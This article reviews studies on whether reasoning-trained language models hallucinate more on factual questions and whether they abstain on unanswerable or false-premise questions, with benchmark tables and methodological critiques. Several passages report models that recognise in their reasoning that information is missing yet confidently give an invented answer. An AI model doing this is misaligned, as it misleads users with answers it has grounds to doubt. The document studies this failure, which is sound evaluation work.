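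Test conditions also differ. The AA-Omniscience prompt discourages guessing, so a model that follows instructions well may decline to answer far more often there than in an ordinary conversation. In the GPT-6 announcement, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so two figures in the same row may come from different amounts of thinking. OpenAI has also moved from PersonQA and SimpleQA to conversations flagged by users, so the GPT-6 card has no figure directly comparable to the 33% hallucination rate that drew attention to o3.

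The leaderboard has one comparison within a single model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 68% accuracy on its "Max" setting and 67% on the next setting down, so the extra effort improved factual recall by at most a percentage point or two. However, both settings already use a great deal of reasoning, and the model has been through reasoning training.

That last limitation applies to almost all the evidence since o1. The comparisons are between reasoning models, and they show that such models can range from guessing at nearly every question to declining half of them. Only a comparison with a model's own backbone could show whether it would have hallucinated less without reasoning training.

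## Does a model get facts wrong more often after it is trained to reason?

Whether a model gets facts wrong more often depends on how the developer trained it. In the broadest comparison of reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, models that had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning got slightly more factual questions right, while models that had only one of the two got fewer right on average. Reasoning before answering usually helps a model recall what it has learned, but reasoning for longer adds little and often leads the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, mostly incorrectly.

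### Twelve reasoning models and their counterparts

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* groups twelve reasoning models by training recipe. Four had cold-start fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (RL), three had only RL, and five had only distillation. The models answered SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions from memory, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B graded the answers. Each cell below gives the non-reasoning counterpart's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

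| Recipe | Counterpart | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Fine-tuning and RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning and RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
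| RL alone | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation | LLaMA-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
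| Distillation | LLaMA-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. The other eight models' average scores across the two tests fell, but by very different amounts. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered about two thirds fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, while Qwen3-14B's average score fell by less than half a point and its TriviaQA score improved.

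The study treats lower accuracy as more hallucination, which is a serious weakness. Its grading prompt allowed for abstention, but the published results give only the share of right answers, so readers can't tell whether a model invented an answer or declined to give one. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini would count as hallucinating more than o4-mini, although it gave far fewer wrong answers.

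Several reasoning models were also not compared with their backbones, the models they were trained from. DeepSeek trained R1 from the pretrained model V3-Base, but the researchers compared it with V3, a finished chat model built on the same base, because V3-Base was too expensive to run. They also compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a chat model because its backbone is not public. Both Qwen3-32B scores come from one model that had already been trained to reason, so comparing them measures the effect of writing out the reasoning rather than the effect of that training.

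That leaves GLM-4-Z1-32B as the only full-recipe model with a pretrained model for comparison. Chance could easily produce its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. Its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from learning to follow instructions, which a pretrained model has not done. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by giving the pretrained models three worked examples.

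The recipes also differ in their training data. DeepSeek's mix for R1 included factual questions, while DeepMath-Zero's data was mathematical. An advantage for "fine-tuning and RL" could therefore come from broader data. The researchers did no training themselves and acknowledge that they could not control for such differences.

### Repetition, contradiction and calibration

To find out how the reasoning models went wrong, the same researchers had Qwen3-32B look for two kinds of failure in the wrong answers of one model from each group. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same faulty reasoning in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. For example, when asked who founded the jazz group Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on the reference answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but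 then answered "Fred Hager".

| Share of wrong answers | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (fine-tuning and RL) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL alone) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distillation) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

(The paper gives the size of the distilled model as 32 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another.)

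Some of these failures are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. In one of the study's examples, DeepMath-Zero repeats an invented line of television dialogue until it reaches its length limit, without giving a final answer. A user would find that useless, but would be less likely to believe it than a confident false answer.

Even so, the two behaviours can explain at most 13 points of the 20-point gap in TriviaQA accuracy between DeepMath-Zero and its backbone. The model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so repetition affected about 10 of every 100 questions and mismatches about 3. The 13-point limit assumes the model would have answered all of those questions correctly without the failures.

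Forgetting is another possible explanation, since training changes the parameters that store a model's knowledge. The researchers found no simple link between the size of the change and the loss of accuracy. Relative to their base models, GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed almost 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B became more accurate. A small change can still do damage if it affects the wrong parameters, so this finding rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, in which larger changes cause more forgetting.

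The study also measured calibration on TriviaQA, using agreement among ten sampled answers as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 (to 0.156) for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 (to 0.183) for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 (to 0.127) for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Qwen3-14B was more accurate on TriviaQA than its base model, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. The study tested only one or two models per recipe, so these figures are weak evidence about the recipes in general.

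In a final test, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. They reported that probes did better on reasoning models trained with the full recipe than on their counterparts, but worse on the other reasoning models than on theirs. They concluded that RL or distillation alone had erased some of the model's internal information about its own uncertainty.

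The published numbers do not support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the same models' TriviaQA accuracies to a tenth of a point. A probe that always predicted "right" would score close to the model's own accuracy, but the researchers tested the probes on a held-out random fifth of the questions, so nine exact matches would be surprising. The probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5% accurate, when always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%. Either the probes learned nothing or the table contains the wrong numbers.

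### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Other studies have found evidence against the idea that RL without a cold start harms factual recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of released models, each pair an ordinary chat model and its reasoning version. The reasoning versions usually recalled more facts. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure entities, DeepSeek-R1 (the reasoning version) scored 51.3% and DeepSeek-V3 (the chat version) scored 43.0%. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, R1 scored 77.8% and V3 scored 54.1%.

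Much of this advantage came from how the models retrieved facts. When asked what procedure code 57.95 stands for, a reasoning model worked down from the chapter to the range of codes to the specific entry, while a chat model tended to answer at once and get it wrong. When the researchers told V3 to recall related facts or codes before answering, the gap on medical codes shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. On PopQA the gap disappeared, with both models at 56.9%. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge but did not retrieve it when answering directly.

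These released models also differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen3 chat models. They used RL to train each model on PopQA facts that were absent from a large sample of web text and that the model had got wrong three times in a row. They then tested it on facts that were common in the sample but that it had also got wrong three times. The training and test questions concerned different types of relation, so the model couldn't carry over a learned answer.

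After RL, the smaller model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly and the larger one 7.05%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts produced less than 1% for both models. Training on fresh samples from the model itself was important to the gain. The smaller model reached 9.62%, almost as much as with RL, when researchers repeatedly sampled its answers and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, but only 2.40% when they used a single fixed batch of samples.

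This shows that RL can make stored facts easier to recall, but not that it reduces hallucination overall. The test used only questions the model had failed, so it could not show whether the model forgot anything it had known. The model still did not answer about nine in ten of the questions correctly.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, directly on trivia by rewarding it for correct TriviaQA answers. An exact match earned 1 point, a response that contained the right answer earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on a lenient measure that ignores differences in phrasing. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%.

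The benefit was much smaller on harder questions. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. The reward also gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and the paper does not report how often the model abstained. The extra correct answers may therefore have come with extra false ones.

The results for RL alone therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the models were trained on different tasks. RL on mathematics left some models worse at trivia, while RL on factual questions improved recall of other facts. The evidence on distillation is more consistent. Zhang and colleagues also found that distilled models often recalled less than other reasoning models, and sometimes less than they had before distillation. They think distilled models copy the appearance of self-correction without really abandoning a wrong idea.

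### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many newer models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes holds the model's stored knowledge fixed, unlike comparing two separately trained models. But it can't show the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes. The developer may also have put less effort into the mode without reasoning.

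Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested models with and without reasoning on 800 SimpleQA questions. Their results are especially useful because they separate wrong answers from abstentions. The error share is what the paper calls the "hallucination ratio", and the last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with a modest amount of it.

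| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 44% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58% → 30% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 40% → 28% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
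| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers as before and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more right answers, but it attempted 29 more questions per hundred and got about two thirds of those wrong. Its error rate on the questions it attempted barely changed.

Qwen3-8B got slightly fewer questions right with reasoning on, but it gave 47 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined to answer far more of them.

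The researchers told most models to answer only if they were sure. They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made both models decline more than 80% of questions. When reasoning was on, they also told Claude to use its whole reasoning budget, so the figures for Claude mix the effect of reasoning with that of a different prompt.

### Why reasoning helps a model recall facts

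A question such as when someone entered a hall of fame has no intermediate steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in that familiar context without reasoning. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the relation.

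GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Among models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those that did not seem to be stored. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

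The 95–98% figure probably overstates what a model knows in general. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data, and a passage of about a hundred words can help a model infer the missing fact, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. They also did not score the few responses in which a model declined to answer, so the figure is weak evidence about abstention.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps a model recall these facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. Much of the benefit for a single answer thus came from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Adding filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens,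 but adding more after that made the results worse.

The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers took the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered wrongly at first but correctly once it was given a list of the first nine.

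This way of remembering is risky because the model may invent the facts it uses to reach an answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of thought with a search-enabled model. On SimpleQA Verified, chains with only true facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question, but this does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

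Their main measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised it for all three models they tested, often by more at larger values of *k*. Pass@*k* measures whether a model can produce a correct answer in *k* tries, but someone who asks once gets only one answer. A model could improve its pass@100 and still be wrong most of the time.

### Longer reasoning often replaces abstentions with errors

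Zhao and colleagues made 14 reasoning models reason for longer, and accuracy hardly changed for most of them. They did this by raising the effort setting, enlarging the reasoning budget or, for open models, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and got about the same share of questions right. Gemini 2.5 did become more accurate, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut it off before it finished.

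Wrong answers often became more common after models were trained to reason. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Most of these changes came from how often the models answered rather than declined. When GPT-OSS-20B used more effort on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer in 93% of cases and answered correctly in 7%. The rise in errors from o1 to o3 would fit the same pattern.

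Zhao and colleagues also describe what they call confirmation bias. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B started with "maybe in 2005" and became "fairly sure" after inventing supporting details. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but only 17% at high effort. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The model did still have much more text left in which to repeat and defend it.

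The paper also offers a theoretical reason why accuracy levels off. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response. However long the model reasons, its response depends only on the question, the model and chance. The response therefore can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model does:

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

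Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If there are *m* equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate:

$$\Pr[\hat R \ne A \mid c] \ge 1-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}$$

If a model learned nothing in training about someone's birthday, which has 365 possible dates, the information term is zero and the model must fail at least 88% of the time, no matter how long it reasons. This is only a lower limit, and pure guessing would fail more often. The formula counts abstention as a failure, so it does not predict that the model will hallucinate. But if longer reasoning makes the model answer more questions and can't make it right more often, the additional answers must be wrong.

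The limit is compatible with the evidence that reasoning aids recall, because it applies to all the information stored in the model, and a direct answer may use only part of that. A short chain of thought can retrieve much of the rest, after which further reasoning retrieves little more. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a search tool on a different set of questions, more reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its error share from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same and the error share rose by more than 10 points.

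By contrast, all five models tested gave fewer wrong answers when the most common of 15 sampled answers was used instead of a single sample, mostly because the most common answer was more often "I don't know".

### When the facts are in the prompt

Some tests give the model the facts, so a hallucination is a failure to read or reason about them correctly. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about small grid-based worlds, chess positions and records of computer sessions. Software tracks the true state of the grids and chessboards and can check each claim against it.

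In the grid worlds, reasoning barely changed the overall error rate. GPT-5.5 made false claims in 4.8% of cases with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood would cover next, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events, but they did not test this.

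Reasoning lowered error rates in the other two settings, so the flat result in the grid worlds is not a general finding about reasoning. In chess, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 39.7% to 19.8%. On the computer sessions, GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to between 3.4% and 5.9%, depending on the effort setting, and Claude's from 20.8% to 13.8% at its maximum setting. Tracking pieces through dozens of moves requires calculation, which reasoning models practise in training. These tests therefore measure working through information more than remembering it.

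Summarizing a document tests faithfulness to a source, not factual accuracy. Vectara, which publishes a leaderboard of hallucination in summaries, tested DeepSeek's models soon after R1 came out and announced the result in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Its follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, gives hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. R1 was more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, though.

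Vectara's explanation largely reconciles these results. According to Plushcap's summary of the follow-up post, the company did not think reasoning itself was the main cause. R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct information that was not in the document, and 71.7% of its hallucinations were harmless additions of this kind. If that share applies to the whole leaderboard, about 4% of R1's summaries contained a more serious error, which is close to V3's total rate. V3's total also includes some harmless additions, so R1 may still have been somewhat worse. A lawyer summarizing a contract would object even to true additions.

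Vectara has since introduced a more detailed leaderboard, so the 2025 figures compare two particular models and are not a guide to current ones. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) examines models that also hallucinate more about images as they reason for longer, but these models may be misreading a picture instead of misremembering a fact.

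## Do reasoning models know when a question cannot be answered?

Reasoning models often detect that a question can't be answered, but answer it anyway. In several studies, models abstained less on such questions after reasoning training, most clearly when the question lacked necessary information. However, the same model usually rejects more false premises when its reasoning is turned on. In small open models, a little targeted training restores much of the missing abstention.

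### Four kinds of unanswerable question

A model's accuracy on answerable questions doesn't show whether it can recognize a question that has no answer. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. It got 90.6% of the answerable questions right but abstained on only 47.0% of the unanswerable ones.

The best response to an unanswerable question depends on why it can't be answered. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight. If it replies "100 mg" instead, it has answered a question about a 20 kg dog. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such failures as answering a question that the user didn't ask.

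Other questions contain a false premise, which the model should point out. One question in *Quantum-Audit* (2026), a test of quantum computing knowledge, assumes that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard computing problems. The algorithm applies only to specific problems such as factoring whole numbers.

A question about an invented entity also has a false premise, but the model may have learned no fact that contradicts it. The model has to recognize that it has no information about the entity. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

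Some questions, such as whether there is life on other planets, are clear and assume nothing false, but nobody knows the answer. Asking the user for more detail would not help, so the model should explain that the answer is unknown.

### Reasoning models abstained less on AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They cover missing information, false premises, unknown answers, matters of opinion, unclear requests and events after the model's training data ended. The researchers made three of the datasets themselves by deleting everything before the final question in answerable mathematics and science problems.

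The main measure is recall, the share of questions where the model should abstain on which it did. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what can't be answered, even if it includes a partial answer. A small language model graded the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had also labelled.

Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to recall. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models, s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with the chat models they were built from. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate.

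Both reasoning models were fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Tulu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released the model from each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tulu 3 is an ordinary chat model, so outcome rewards may reduce abstention even in a model that doesn't write long chains of thought.

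With its reasoning budget raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of school mathematics problems and got worse on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed.

A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall for both chat and reasoning models, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that the models fail partly because they answer by default.

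*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six more pairs of chat and reasoning models, using a prompt which warned that information might be missing. The chat models did better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering. The researchers conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. However, they report the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if a model got better at answering and abstained as often as before.

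### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They built the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset from about 40,000 answerable problems, mostly from competitions. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote each suitable problem in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes successful, so about one in eight rewritten problems may be flawed. They tested the models on 246 problems that people had verified.

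Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on answerable problems, using an outcome reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused less often on SUM, UMWP (unanswerable word problems) and SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The paper's headline figure, a fall of more than 80%, is a relative decline from average refusal rates that were already 20% or less before training.

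The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell in this table gives the refusal rate after standard training, then the rate after training with SUM.

| Model | UMWP | SUM | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
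| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model barely responded to training until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. Accuracy on answerable math problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, though some models lost up to 10 points on a 40-question competition test.

The SelfAware results can't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge even outside mathematics, because every SelfAware question was unanswerable and all the answerable questions in the other tests were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% might partly reflect a tendency to refuse factual questions even when it could answer them.

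### One problem worked through

The paper illustrates the effect with a competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, then erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, or 602/17. Which number did they erase?

Let *a* be the first number, *n* the count of numbers and *e* the erased one. The sum of the full set is *n*(2*a* + *n* − 1)/2, so

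$$\frac{\frac{n(2a+n-1)}{2}-e}{n-1}=\frac{602}{17}$$

The remaining numbers add up to a whole number, so *n* − 1 must be a multiple of 17. If *a* is 1, only *n* = 69 works. The full set then adds up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 numbers to 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

To make the problem unanswerable, o3-mini deleted the condition that the numbers begin with 1. Four sets of numbers then fit the description:

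| Numbers on the board | Sum | Erased number | Sum of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 2,415 | 7 | 2,408 |
| 10 to 61 | 1,846 | 40 | 1,806 |
| 18 to 52 | 1,225 | 21 | 1,204 |
| 27 to 44 | 639 | 37 | 602 |

After standard training, the model assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra from there was correct, so a reader who checked only the calculation would miss the mistake.

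The model trained with SUM correctly replied "I don't know", but it wrongly claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit, when only four do. Training rewarded the words "I don't know" regardless of the explanation, so high refusal rates don't prove that a model has correctly identified what is missing.

### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

In many wrong answers, the chain of thought shows that the model had noticed the missing information. On AbstentionBench, reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem lacked a necessary fact. They often noticed the problem early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. In tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues, models identified the missing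 information within about the first quarter of the chain.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave SUM problems to five open reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some of the failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reasoning until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers interrupted those long chains and demanded an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of the cases.

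The same researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were more than 80% accurate. The probes may have been detecting what the model had just written, such as a remark that a value was missing, so their accuracy adds little to the evidence from the chains of thought.

People seem to handle unanswerable questions more efficiently. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that 83 participants abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. But the participants had an easier task, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out in a free response that a question was unanswerable, although their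 prompt did mention that possibility.

### Things that do not exist

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of responses that did not abstain.

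The table shows some of the results for invented names of events, places and creative works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
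| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

When asked directly whether an invented thing existed, GPT-OSS-20B almost always answered that it didn't. But the model usually gave a false detail if the question assumed that the thing existed. A user who suspects that something is made up can therefore learn more by first asking whether it exists.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but their comparison supports this only weakly because it includes no matched pairs. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instead of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's backbone. Size could matter, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 hallucinated more than the 14-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rates in the table. Gemini 3.6 Flash can reason, but they list it separately from the reasoning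 models.

GPT-OSS-20B's rates were lower at medium effort than at low effort on nearly every type of question, so more effort did not make it worse. These figures exclude responses in which the model ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. This happened often at higher effort, so the figures for the two settings may cover somewhat different questions.

Even an abstention can contain false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as abstentions, from a range of models, and found that 17% contained invented or incorrect information about related topics.

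### False premises and newer models

Turning reasoning on helps models reject false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models on about 13,000 claims concerning health, science and general knowledge, phrasing each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting it. All six handled false claims better with reasoning on. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on false claims rose from 45.1% to 58.1% at medium effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 68.6% to 73.7%.

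Some of this improvement came from models disagreeing more often in general. Qwen3-8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 points on true ones. Models also gave fewer neutral answers with reasoning on, which lowered most models' accuracy on partly true claims. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when users demanded supporting evidence.

Reasoning may help more with false premises than with missing information because a false premise often conflicts with a fact the model has learned. A chain of thought can help the model recall that fact, as it does on closed-book questions, but it can't help the model recall details it never learned, such as the weight of a particular user's dog.

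Newer commercial models still accept many false premises. On 350 false-premise questions in *Quantum-Audit*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.1%. The same models scored 75% to 81% on ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, scored 57.7% on the false-premise questions, so the newer models have improved only modestly.

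Anthropic included a false-premise test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The original chart's caption called these figures a "dishonesty rate", which one reader thought was probably a labelling mistake.

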